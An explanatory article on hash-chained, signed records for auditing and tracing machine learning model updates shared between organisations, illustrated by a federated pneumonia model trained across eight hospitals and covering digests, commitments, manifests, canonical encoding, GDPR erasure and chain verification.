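# Hash-chained records for auditing and tracing model updates shared between organisations

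## Why parties that distrust one another keep a shared record of model updates

A hash-chained record of model updates is a log that several organisations keep together while they train, modify or oversee one machine learning model. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of a model file, details of how the file was produced, and the fingerprint of the previous entry, so later changes to an old entry can be detected. The technique comes from work around 1990 on dating electronic documents. Its use for machine learning is more recent, and addresses the problem that organisations working on the same model seldom have a common account of what happened to it.

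### Eight hospitals and one bad round

Suppose that eight hospitals want a model that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays. None has enough images alone, and privacy rules prevent them from sharing their images with each other. Medical data are usually divided in this way. Boutros (2026) observes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that there may be plenty of patients overall, but their records are spread across many health systems that cannot easily merge them. The hospitals therefore use federated learning, in which each one trains the model on its own data without sending the data elsewhere, and a server averages the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In September 2026, seven hospitals across Europe were testing a federated learning platform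 on real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

A model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. The hospitals' model has 100 million weights, so a full copy takes 400 MB at four bytes per weight. A checkpoint is a stored copy of the weights at one moment. A model update is either a change to the weights or the new weights themselves. A party can submit an update, or the server can produce one by combining submissions.

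Training runs for 200 rounds. At the start of a round the server sends every hospital the current shared weights. Each hospital takes a small batch of its own images, computes how each weight should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves all the weights a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch. A hospital with 30,000 images that works through them once in batches of 50 takes 600 such steps, and nobody outside sees any of them. It then returns its new weights, and the server averages the eight files in proportion to the number of training examples behind each:

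$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the file from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that hospital trained on, and $n$ is the total over all eight hospitals. A hospital with 30,000 of 120,000 images contributes a quarter of every weight in the new model. By the end, the server has received 1,600 submissions and produced 200 combined models, a total of 1,800 files and 720 GB.

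Suppose the shared model gets worse in round 120. On a test set that all eight accept, it now finds 84 percent of the pneumonia cases, down from 91 percent. Hospital A blames Hospital C, which has just connected a new scanner. Hospital C says that it trained exactly as before and that the server must have corrupted its file or given it the wrong share in the average. The company that runs the server denies this and blames Hospital F.

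To settle the matter they would need to know which version of the model was live at each hospital and when, which eight files went into the average and who sent them, what data each hospital trained on, and who approved the new model for use. Every party has some relevant logs. But Hospital C keeps its logs on its own machines, where its administrators could have rewritten them. If Hospital C now produces the weights it says it sent in round 120, and the server company produces a different file that it says it received, an outsider has no reason to believe one over the other. Checking the files against the combined model doesn't help, because countless different sets of eight files have the same average.

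*Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem among hospitals that jointly train a model to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Each hospital evaluates its local model only locally, so the people who use the shared model cannot tell which contribution is making it worse or whether the X-rays were genuine. The participants must also trust the server, which decides whose updates to accept and how to weight them. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes this arrangement as a single point of failure that leaves no audit trail when trust breaks down. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) reports that most deployments still have such a coordinator, and that it commonly handles admission, checkpoint distribution and averaging.

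Federated learning in its original form deliberately kept very little that could serve as evidence. McMahan and colleagues argued that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", since the server has no reason to store them once it has applied them, and that the averaging does not need to know where an update came from. This reasoning is sound for millions of phones, where the worry is what an update might reveal about its owner, but it could leave eight institutions without the evidence they need to explain a missed diagnosis. Some medical systems still work this way. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, a study at three sites over 50 rounds, the software retained only the weights from the final round, so nobody could have gone back to examine a fault in an earlier one.

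In the same study, additional rounds improved the model's performance at some sites and reduced it at others, which the researchers attributed to possible drift or overfitting to the dominant patterns in the data. So Hospital A may see a worse model in round 120 even if no hospital did anything wrong. But mistakes do happen. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, reported wrong labels at one participating site and subtle errors that were found only after training, although the shared model did not suffer. A labelling mistake is probably a more likely cause of the problem in round 120 than sabotage. A good record also helps most with such mistakes, because nobody had a motive to falsify the record when they made it.

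### Digests, signatures and commitments

A hash function saves the eight hospitals from having to send every file to every other hospital. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest, and the same file always gives the same digest. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the digest is 32 bytes long. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing a single letter leaves no visible resemblance between the two digests. Changing one weight out of 100 million has the same effect. The digests of all 1,800 files in the example total 57,600 bytes, less than a small photograph.

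Many different files must share any given digest, because there are far more possible files than digests. The digest is useful as a fingerprint because nobody can find two such files in practice. This requirement has two versions. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. This protects Hospital C from Hospital D, which might otherwise replace C's recorded update with a corrupted one and let C take the blame. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both. This protects the other hospitals from C. Without it, C could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmful file in round 120, and show investigators the harmless one, which would match the record.

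Collision resistance is harder to achieve than second-preimage resistance. For an ideal hash function with 256-bit digests, finding a collision by trial takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, and finding a second file that matches a given one takes about $2^{256}$. Both are infeasible, but some real functions have lost collision resistance while second preimages remained infeasible. A record shared by members who distrust one another needs collision resistance because the author of a file may be dishonest. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) argues that someone who signs a document has an interest in using the signature scheme properly, whereas a dishonest user of a dated record may pick a hash function for which collisions are easy to find.

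A digest identifies the content of a file but not who submitted it, so the hospitals also use digital signatures. Hospital C generates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. In round 120 it uses the secret key to sign a short message containing the round number, its own name and the digest of its update. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message, and nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes the check. If the server company signs a receipt for the same digest, this settles any dispute over which file it received, because either the two digests agree or one party has signed something false. The signature proves only that someone used Hospital C's secret key, so anyone who steals that key can sign as Hospital C.

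Sometimes a party should commit to a statement before the others may read it. Suppose that eight hospitals each test the new model on their own patients, and that none wants to report first, because those who report later could adjust their figures to fit. Hospital C, which found 84 percent, appends a secret random value of 32 bytes to its figure, hashes the two together and publishes the digest as its commitment. Once all eight have published their digests, they reveal their figures and random values, and everyone recomputes the digests. Collision resistance stops Hospital C from presenting 91 in place of 84. The random value keeps the figure secret until the reveal. Without it, a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 digests matched. A digest alone hides only documents too unpredictable to guess, such as a file of 100 million trained weights, although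 Haber and Stornetta held that sending only digests keeps documents completely private.

### From laboratory notebooks to audit logs

The idea of linking digests began with a question about patents. Haber and Stornetta start from the laboratory notebook, in which an inventor makes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages so that nobody can add or remove a page without leaving marks. In contrast, someone can alter a digital file without leaving any trace on the disk. A trusted service could keep dated copies, but it might collude with a client to back-date a document. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed including data from the preceding certificate in each new one, a method now known as linked timestamping. The service cannot insert a back-dated certificate, because it has already issued the ones that would have had to follow it. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate a false chain long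 enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. To prevent this, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed printing a daily summary digest in newspaper advertisements, which many libraries keep on microfilm.

Haber and Stornetta call a document tamper-unpredictable if nobody has the knowledge or the reason to falsify it until long after its creation. For example, a company that time-stamps all its papers every day does so before it knows which of them will turn out to be incriminating. Hospital C's mislabelled scans are a similar case. When the hospital logs round 120, it does not know that anything is wrong, and by the time it finds out, the entry can no longer be changed. A hospital that sets out to corrupt the model knows from the start what it will want to hide, so the argument does not apply to it.

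If a hash function breaks, every old time-stamp that relies on it comes into doubt, although last year's bank transfers stay valid. The remedy is to stamp everything again with a new function before the old one fails. The 1991 paper recommended re-stamping only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by requiring the new stamp to cover the document too, because someone who can compute collisions could otherwise swap the document. The hospitals therefore need to keep the 720 GB of model files as well as the 57,600 bytes of digests, so that they can hash the files again when they move to a new function.

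Computer security researchers applied the idea to audit logs, in which a machine records what its users and programs do. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used a hash chain and a succession of keys, each erased after use, to protect the entries a machine writes before an attacker takes it over. They acknowledged that the attacker controls what the machine writes after the takeover, and that no cryptography can prevent entries from being deleted. Preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

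A record is tamper-evident if changes to it show, and tamper-proof if changes are impossible. Writers on machine learning often confuse the two. Lo and colleagues, who store digests on a blockchain (a ledger of which every participant holds a copy), credit it with an "intrinsic tamper-proof design", but the design they describe only makes tampering harder. To revise an old entry, someone would have to update all the later ones in every participant's copy. Hospital C could not do that alone, but all eight hospitals acting together could. A regulator or a patient's lawyer who arrived afterwards with no earlier digest to compare would see a consistent ledger.

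Tampering also goes undetected unless somebody checks for it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach dropped the older assumption that the machine keeping the log is honest until an attacker arrives. In their design, the log-keeper may cheat from the first entry, so auditors must keep demanding proofs from it, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. This fits the hospitals better, since any party might be dishonest from round 1, but it requires them to keep checking the digests.

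### Where such records are proposed, and for what

Joint training between competitors is the setting most similar to that of the hospitals. MELLODDY, a consortium of pharmaceutical companies that trained drug-discovery models together, kept a shared ledger for this purpose. The companies wanted a better common model but had strong reasons to keep their compounds secret from one another.

Another setting is a supply chain in which one company trains a base model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) and a third deploys it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose clinicians use a vendor's model to draft visit notes. Months later, the patient safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results, often where the model had drafted the note. Investigators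 need to know which version was active during those visits, what it was trained on and who approved its wider use, but the answers are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files, tracking tools and e-mail. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because each organisation keeps its own part of the record in its own format.

The third setting is the enforcement of rules on large training runs, where a developer trains alone and a government or a foreign counterpart wants assurance that the run stayed within agreed limits. The developer would record digests of its checkpoints during training so that an inspector could later request the files and check them against the digests. But the developer is both the record keeper and the party under suspicion, and it knows in advance what an inspector will look for, so much of the reassurance that Haber and Stornetta drew from tamper-unpredictable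 documents is missing.

In all of these settings the record has three uses. First, it helps with tracing, which means working back from a bad model, such as that of round 120, to the submissions that went into it. Second, it supports rollback, a deliberate return to an earlier model. If the hospitals fetch the round 119 checkpoint from a backup, they can use its recorded digest to confirm that they have the right file. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) proposes this kind of check for systems that remove one participant's influence from a trained model. Third, it lets the parties hold one another responsible, because signed entries tie submissions and approvals to particular organisations. Balla and Lalis apply this to the server itself, with a design that keeps the server but makes its decisions in each round attributable.

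Matching digests alone are not enough for any of these uses. A mismatch reveals that someone changed an update after it was recorded. But a match does not show that the update is trustworthy or free of malicious parameters, as *iGRAIL* (2026) cautions about a blockchain-based system for healthcare models. Nor does a match show that the details recorded with the update are true. If Hospital C falsely records that it trained on 30,000 correctly labelled scans, the chain will preserve that statement just as it would a true one.

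## What to put in each record and how to hash it

When the hospitals investigate round 120, they will have only what each party wrote down at the time. Nobody can work out from the finished weights which random seed a hospital used, or in what order it processed 30,000 scans. Before round 1, the members therefore have to agree on what every record must contain and exactly how to turn it into a digest.

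### A hospital's record for round 57

Below is a complete record for Hospital C's update in round 57. The values are examples, and each digest is shortened from 64 hexadecimal characters. Hospital C writes and signs the first part. The log adds the last three lines on receipt, because Hospital C cannot know whose record will arrive just before its own.

```
kind:             hospital-update, version 1
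round:            57
author:           hospital-c
parents:          sha256 7be1...0c04   (combined model, round 56)
weights:          sha256 c94a...77e1   (root digest of the model files)
data
  images:         30000
  set:            sha256 51d8...be7a
  order:          sha256 e02f...1193
  patients:       commitment 88b3...f05c
code
  program:        sha256 3fa6...29d0
  processor:      model and driver version
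settings
  optimiser:      plain gradient descent, no stored state
  learning rate:  "0.01"
  batch size:     50
  steps:          600
  seed:           570003
tests
  test set:       sha256 a61c...882f
  pneumonia:      868 found of 1000
  false alarms:   94 of 1000
vote on parent:   commitment 0d97...4ab8
approver:         c-release-2
finished:         2026-03-09T21:40:00Z
signatures:       hospital-c, c-release-2
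---
received:         2026-03-09T21:52:13Z
previous entry:   sha256 f41b...6d35
log signature:    server company
```

With full digests and signatures this takes up less than 2 KB, so all 1,800 records fit in under 4 MB.

The parents field identifies the model that Hospital C started from. Tracing and rollback both depend on it. It also exposes the common mistake of training from the wrong model. If Hospital C's machine had missed a download and trained from the round 55 model, this field would contain that model's digest. In the server's record for a combined model, the same field lists the eight submissions and the share each one received. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, an industry coalition that sets a standard for tracing the origin of media files, similarly recommends recording the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients of each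 checkpoint.

The weights field shows which file Hospital C submitted and lets anyone confirm later that a backup matches it. The number of images is left readable because the server needs it to compute the average, and the other hospitals can use it to check the server's arithmetic.

Two digests describe the data, one for the set of images and one for the order in which Hospital C used them. The order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so the same images in another order give a different model. C2PA warns that an attacker can poison a model through the order alone. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) lists the hash of every training item and the sequence of items among the things needed to repeat a training run. The seed may not be enough to recover the sequence, since a new version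 of a software library may shuffle differently from the same seed. Hospital C keeps the full sequence, which takes 120 KB at four bytes per position, and puts only its digest in the log. The digest of the set is useful even before anyone opens it, because it stays the same until the data change. If Hospital C fills it in honestly, it first changes in the round in which the new scanner's images came in.

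The code and settings fields are for anyone who wants to repeat the training. The program digest covers the training software packaged with all its libraries, so the record doesn't have to list dozens of version numbers. The record includes the processor because the same program can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware. Berghoff also lists the architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the state of the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Hospital C's optimiser has no state, but others carry running averages from step to step, and a repeat that starts without them will end with different weights. Berghoff estimates that storing these averages doubles the space per checkpoint. That holds for optimisers that keep one extra number per weight, but Adam, a very common one, keeps two, which would add 800 MB to each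 400 MB checkpoint.

A test result means little unless the reader knows which test produced it, so the record includes the digest of the test set. With these results from every hospital in every round, the members can see when the decline began and whose submission first scored badly.

The author and the approver sign separately, because the person who ran the training should not decide whether to release the result. The vote on the parent is Hospital C's judgement on whether the round 56 model is fit for use with patients, and it stays hidden until all eight have voted. The finishing time comes from Hospital C's own clock, so it proves little on its own. The true time must fall after the round 56 model was created, because the record contains that model's digest, and before the time on the log's receipt.

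*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed statements about a model into integrity claims (this is the file), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and claims about properties such as a test score. Hospital C's record contains all three. Anyone with the file can check the digest of the weights in a second, but checking the score also requires the test set, and checking the account of the training requires the scans and the means to train again.

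### One digest for a model made of many files

The weights field contains a single digest, but a model usually consists of several files. Hospital C's update has two weight files of about 200 MB each and three small text files. The first text file describes the network's layers, the second specifies how to scale an X-ray before it enters the model, and the third lists the names of the two possible answers, "clear" and "pneumonia", in order. The small files matter as much as the large ones, because swapping the two names in the third file would reverse every diagnosis even if the weights were unchanged.

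The usual solution is a manifest, a list of all the files with the digest of each:

```
config.json             sha256 19c0...
labels.json             sha256 f3d2...
preprocessing.json      sha256 82ab...
weights-1.safetensors   sha256 60e7...
weights-2.safetensors   sha256 d51f...
```

Hospital C then hashes the manifest itself. The result, the root digest, depends on every byte of every file and on every file name. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, works similarly. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists all the files with their digests and signs the whole list once. The signature is in a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to alter the model files. CoSAI recommends the format and reports that NVIDIA has used it for every model in its public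 catalogue since March 2025.

If each file is signed separately, users can mix and match signed files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Somebody could combine the weights of round 57 with the scaling rules of round 40, and every signature would still be valid. Even with a good manifest, a careless verifier can miss similar changes. *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a code change to the software that implements OMS, warns about verifiers that only check whether each file's digest appears somewhere in the list. Such a verifier can miss a renamed file, two files with their names exchanged, or a deleted file. The verifier has to rebuild the complete manifest from the files on disk and compare it with the signed one. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed model made verification fail.

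Hashing each file separately also saves time, mainly for large models. An ordinary processor core computes SHA-256 at very roughly 2 GB a second, so it takes a fraction of a second to hash 400 MB and about six minutes over the whole project to hash all 720 GB of the hospitals' files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. One core would need about 17 minutes to hash it, but 16 cores working on different files could finish in about one minute if the disks kept up. CoSAI therefore suggests a single hash only for small models, a hash per file for larger ones, and hashes of portions of files for extremely large ones. Per-file hashes also let a user who needs only some of the files verify just those. If the hospitals split files, they must all use the same piece size, because 1 GB and 2 GB pieces give different digests for the same file.

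Hospital C should compute the digest on the training machine as soon as step 600 ends. CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and a digest computed after the upload would match the altered file.

### Why honest copies fail to match

A digest is designed to change with any difference in the data, however small or harmless. Many mismatches will therefore have innocent causes, but members who distrust one another may read them as fraud.

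The manifest and the record are text, and the same content can have many textual forms. These two lines say the same thing and have unrelated digests:

```
{"round":57,"images":30000}
{"images": 30000, "round": 57}
```

One program may write the learning rate as 0.01 and another as 1e-2, so the members need a canonical form, a rule that allows exactly one way of writing any given content. It would typically put the fields in alphabetical order, remove optional spaces and set how to write numbers. CoSAI calls for a canonical form before signing but leaves the details to the format. Hospital C's record avoids the worst problems by using whole numbers for test results (868 of 1,000, not 86.8 percent) and storing the learning rate as text. The members could also keep the exact bytes that Hospital C signed and never rewrite them, so that verifiers hash those bytes before interpreting them.

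A more dangerous fault is the opposite one, where a careless encoding gives two different records the same bytes, so their digests match even though nobody has broken the hash function. For example, if a program joins the values of two fields with nothing between them, 4 excluded scans and 12 corrected labels become "412", and so do 41 excluded scans and 2 corrected labels. Hospital C could record one pair and later present the other. Naming each field and marking where it ends prevents this. Starting every record with its kind, as the example does, prevents anyone from passing off one kind of record as another.

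Model files bring further causes:

- Hospital C saves the same 100 million numbers in a different file format, with a different header or with the layers in another order.
- The verifier's copy contains an extra file. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a release of the software behind OMS, skips the files of the version-control program Git by default, and a verifier with a different rule about what to skip will get a different list.
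- The verifier never downloaded the weights. Some model repositories first deliver a short placeholder for each large file. IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users to fetch the real files, and to make sure that they have not added, removed or modified any, before they check a signature.

Hashing the numbers instead of the files would give the same digest after a change of file format. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard that expired in October 2026, proposes hashing all the weights in a canonical order, or layer by layer for large models. Hospital C would have to state the order and the number format in the record. The verifier must still compare bytes, because positive and negative zero are equal in arithmetic but have different bytes. The Sigstore release could hash only files and pieces of files, so the hospitals would need their own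 tool to hash the weights. They would still need digests of the small text files.

Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save space, changes a model's digest whatever encoding is used. Suppose a hospital wants to run the finished model on a small computer next to the X-ray machine and reduces each weight from four bytes to one, which shrinks the file from 400 MB to 100 MB. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12, and nearly every other weight changes too. The result is a new model, and it needs a new record with the original as its parent. CoSAI requires a new signature for every quantised or otherwise derived model. Sharif's draft goes further, with a record that contains the digests of both models, the method, the digest of the conversion program and the largest error in each layer.

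With such a record, anyone who has the original can repeat the conversion and compare the result, which takes far less computation than repeating the training. But small errors don't show that the smaller model is safe. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7 percent. If an attacker has prepared the original weights in this way, a correct conversion with ordinary errors can still produce a harmful model. The hospitals would have to test the quantised model itself and record the result under that model's own digest.

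### Binding the report to the weights

Suppose Hospital C trains twice in round 57. The first run produces an update that finds 868 of 1,000 pneumonia cases. The second, with too high a learning rate, produces one that finds 790. For each run, Hospital C signs the digest of the weights in one document and the test report in another. Later somebody attaches the first run's report to the second run's weights. Both signatures are valid and both digests match, so nobody can detect the swap from the two documents.

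To prevent this, Hospital C puts the root digest of the weights inside the report and signs the digest of the whole:

$$d = H(\text{report},\ H(\text{manifest of model files}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, and the comma stands for an encoding that keeps the two parts distinct. Changing the weights or any line of the report changes $d$. By signing $d$, Hospital C therefore commits to the claim that this report belongs to these weights, whether or not the report is true.

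The OMS format did not yet do this when Maruseac and colleagues announced it in June 2025. It had an optional section for further details, but support for custom fields was still planned, and the Sigstore release four months later also left descriptions of the model for the future. Hospital C could instead save the report as another file in the model's folder, so that the manifest covers it. But the report could not then contain the manifest's root digest, because Hospital C would need the finished report to compute the digest and the digest to finish the report. It is cleaner to hash the model files first, then write the root digest into the record and sign the record, as in the example.

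The same rule applies to statements that come later or from other parties. If a regulator tests the round 57 model the following year, its report must include the digest of the model it tested. Sharif applies the rule to whole stages of a model's life, so the signed record for the weights contains the digest of the record for the training data. If someone later replaces the data record, its digest will no longer match the one in the weights record.

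### Hiding values that others could guess

Some fields in the record are private. Hospital C might not want its competitors to know how many patients it treats, and its vote on the round 56 model must stay hidden until the others have voted. A plain digest would hide neither, since a vote has only two possible values and a laptop can hash and compare every patient count below one million in about a second.

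Hospital C therefore records a commitment to each, as it would for test figures before a joint reveal:

$$c = H(s,\ v)$$

Here $v$ is the value and $s$, the salt, is the secret string of 32 random bytes.

Every value needs its own salt. If Hospital C used one salt for the whole record, revealing the vote would also reveal the salt for the patient count, and the others could find the count in a second. A keyed hash has the same problem because it uses one secret key for many values, so nobody else can check a single value without receiving the key to all of them. Hospital C must also keep its salts safe, because without them it cannot prove what it committed to. A party with something to hide might lose a salt deliberately, so the members should agree in advance to treat a lost salt as a refusal to answer.

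Scans are less obviously guessable, but another hospital may have a copy, because patients take their images with them when they move. If Hospital D has the same file as Hospital C, it can hash its copy and find out whether Hospital C trained on it. If Hospital C hashed the image together with its label, Hospital D can try both labels and learn the diagnosis too. Berghoff argues that the hashes a developer discloses during a check do not leak any information about the training data. In practice, this is true only for an X-ray that nobody else has, since nobody could guess the exact value of every pixel. An outside auditor who checks that one scan belongs to the set also receives the digests of some of the others as part of the proof. Hospital C should therefore salt each scan separately. For 30,000 scans, the salts take up 960 KB.

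### Personal data and the right to erasure

A log that nobody can change without detection conflicts with laws that give people the right to have their data deleted. The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to keep personal data off the log, including names, patient numbers, digests of individual scans, and free-text comments, which might contain names. A plain digest of a patient number doesn't protect it, because a ten-digit number has at most ten billion values and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

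Hospitals in the European Union are subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form in July 2026, deal with shared, distributed ledgers whose participants can detect changes. A log that one server company runs might fall outside that description, but the GDPR still applies to it and the difficulty is the same.

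The EDPB generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain. Where it is necessary, the EDPB prefers storing only a proof that the data exist, such as a keyed hash or a commitment, and keeping the data themselves elsewhere. It considers that unsalted hashes generally give too little protection on a public blockchain, and it regards even a salted hash of personal data as personal data. Once the organisation has deleted the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the algorithm remains unbroken and the salt never leaked.

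It is less clear how far an organisation may rely on this. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the EDPB advises against registering personal data on a blockchain in hashed form, because requests for correction or erasure are then difficult to grant. Salted hashes therefore seem acceptable only as a fallback for personal data that have to be on the blockchain. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected the view that a blockchain's immutability overrides the GDPR, and declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. It is more favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. It considers them useless to anyone once the data and the secret value are gone. A salted SHA-256 digest falls just short of that standard, because its secrecy depends on attackers having limited computing power.

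Suppose a patient whose X-ray was among the 30,000 in round 57 exercises a legal right to have Hospital C erase it. The log contains only one digest for the whole set, which Hospital C computed from 30,000 salted digests, one per scan, that it keeps on its own machines. Hospital C deletes the scan, the label and the salt, including any copies it gave to auditors, but keeps the scan's 32-byte digest. Nobody can now trace that digest to the patient, but Hospital C can still combine it with the other 29,999 to reproduce the value in the log, and all later entries remain valid.

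This works only if Hospital C planned for it. If it had used a single salt for the whole set, deleting that salt would leave it unable to prove anything about the other scans. Generating all the salts from one master key would save most of the 960 KB, but anyone with the key could regenerate the deleted salt. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and warns that compliance may require deleting the whole blockchain if it was not designed for deletion.

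Once one of the scans is erased, nobody can exactly repeat Hospital C's training for round 57, so any check that does so must happen before the deletion. Erasing the scan also doesn't remove its influence on the weights in round 57 or in any later model.

Staff have the same rights as patients. The EDPB counts a public key as personal data if others could reasonably use it to identify a person, so the key of the person who approved the update probably qualifies. The record therefore contains "c-release-2" instead of a name, and Hospital C keeps the list that links the two. The hospitals need each entry in that list for as long as someone might have to answer for the approval, and should delete it afterwards. Corrections are easier to reconcile with an append-only log. If Hospital C finds it miscounted its test results, it adds a new record that cancels the old one. The EDPB accepts this in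 some cases, even though the old record remains visible. Where the law requires the wrong data to disappear, however, Hospital C has to erase them in the same way as the scan.

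## Linking the records and checking that none has changed

A year after round 57, Hospital C could write a second version of its record with better test results and sign it with the same key. Both signatures would be valid. The log makes such a replacement detectable by adding the previous entry's digest to each record. The latest digest, called the head, therefore depends on every record so far, and an auditor who has the head can check a copy of the log from any source, even a dishonest one. We assume throughout that the auditor already has the correct head from a source that the log's operator could not influence.

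### A chain of three records

The digest of entry $t$ is

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\ r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is record number $t$, and $H$ and the comma mean the same as in the earlier formulas. The "previous entry" line in Hospital C's record for round 57 contains $h_{t-1}$. The first record has no predecessor, so the members agree on a fixed first value, $h_0$.

Suppose the log contains three records, from Hospitals A, B and C, and the auditor has the head, $h_3$. Someone with access to the log then replaces Hospital B's record, $r_2$, with a different one, $r_2^*$.

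| Entry | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1 = H(h_0, r_1)$ | $h_1$ |
| 2 | $h_2 = H(h_1, r_2)$ | $h_2^* = H(h_1, r_2^*)$ |
| 3 | $h_3 = H(h_2, r_3)$ | $h_3^* = H(h_2^*, r_3)$ |

Nobody touched Hospital C's record, but the digest of entry 3 changes because the digest of entry 2 is one of its inputs.

Where the mismatch appears depends on how much the intruder changed. If the intruder changed only the record, the recomputed digest of entry 2 differs from the stored one. If the intruder also replaced the stored digest, the mismatch appears at entry 3, which still contains the old $h_2$ as its previous digest. If the intruder recomputed every digest from entry 2 to the end, the log has no internal mismatch, and the only sign of the change is that the log ends in $h_3^*$ instead of $h_3$.

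*AuditWeave* (2026), which describes software for recording evidence about AI-assisted work, runs both internal checks on every event and says that a failure localises the tampering to a specific event. That is true of a careless change, but not if the intruder recomputed the rest of the chain. To find such a change, the auditor needs an older list of the digests. In a log of 1,800 entries, the auditor can start by comparing the old and new digests of entry 900. If they agree, everything up to entry 900 is unchanged and the auditor can look in the second half. Halving the remaining range each time finds the first altered entry in at most 11 comparisons.

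Inserting, deleting or reordering records in the middle of the log also changes every later digest, but cutting records off the end leaves the remaining digests unchanged. If someone deletes Hospital C's record, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain with head $h_2$. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". Its verifier therefore accepts as input a head and an entry count that the auditor has stored elsewhere.

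### Why two histories cannot share a head

The auditor's check is only as good as the claim that nobody can construct a different history with the same head. To see why this holds, suppose that someone has produced two different histories of 1,800 records, and mark the digests and records of one of them with a prime. If the heads are equal, then

$$H(h_{1799},\ r_{1800}) = H(h'_{1799},\ r'_{1800})$$

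If the inputs on the two sides differ, they form a collision in $H$. If they are the same, then the last records are identical, and so are the digests $h_{1799}$ and $h'_{1799}$. The same comparison then applies to entry 1,799, to entry 1,798, and so on. Since the histories differ somewhere, there must be an entry where the inputs differ but the digests agree, which gives a collision.

Anyone with both histories could find the collision by rehashing all 3,600 records, so forging a history is at least as hard as finding a collision. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) calls the argument tight because extracting the collision involves no guessing.

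Suppose one history has 1,800 records and the other 1,809. If the walk backwards finds no collision, the shorter history runs out first, and its fixed first value $h_0$ must equal the digest of entry 9 in the longer one. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence* starts its chain from a string of zeros, which could in principle be the digest of some input. As far as anyone knows, finding such an input is also infeasible, but this is a separate assumption from collision resistance. The hospitals can avoid this assumption by choosing a first value that is too short to be a digest, or by hashing each entry's number along with its content, as *AuditWeave* does. With numbered entries, the inputs differ at the head, since one contains 1,800 and the other 1,809.

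*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) gives the same argument for records of AI systems and calls the property "non-equivocation". The name slightly overstates the property, because although nobody can produce two histories with the same head, an operator could still give two auditors different heads.

A simple chain also cannot be fully checked if a record is lost. If the log loses the record of entry 2, for example, nobody can recompute $h_2$. The auditor can still start from the copy of $h_2$ in entry 3 and check everything after it, but can no longer connect entry 1 to the head. Haber and Stornetta proposed a variant in which each certificate contains links to several earlier ones, so that not every user would have to keep their certificate. The extra links also make forgery harder, because an inserted document would have to match several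 digests at once.

### The audit-trail software of Ojewale and colleagues

The Python library that Ojewale and colleagues built for language models is a small working example of such a chain. It writes each event as one line of a text file. Each line contains an event identifier, a timestamp, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, the previous digest and the event's own digest. The fuller format they recommend also includes the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event and space for a signature. The library computes each digest by applying SHA-256 to the text of the event and the previous digest. For the first event, it uses the word "GENESIS" as the previous digest, which also solves the problem of unequal lengths because no SHA-256 digest has seven letters.

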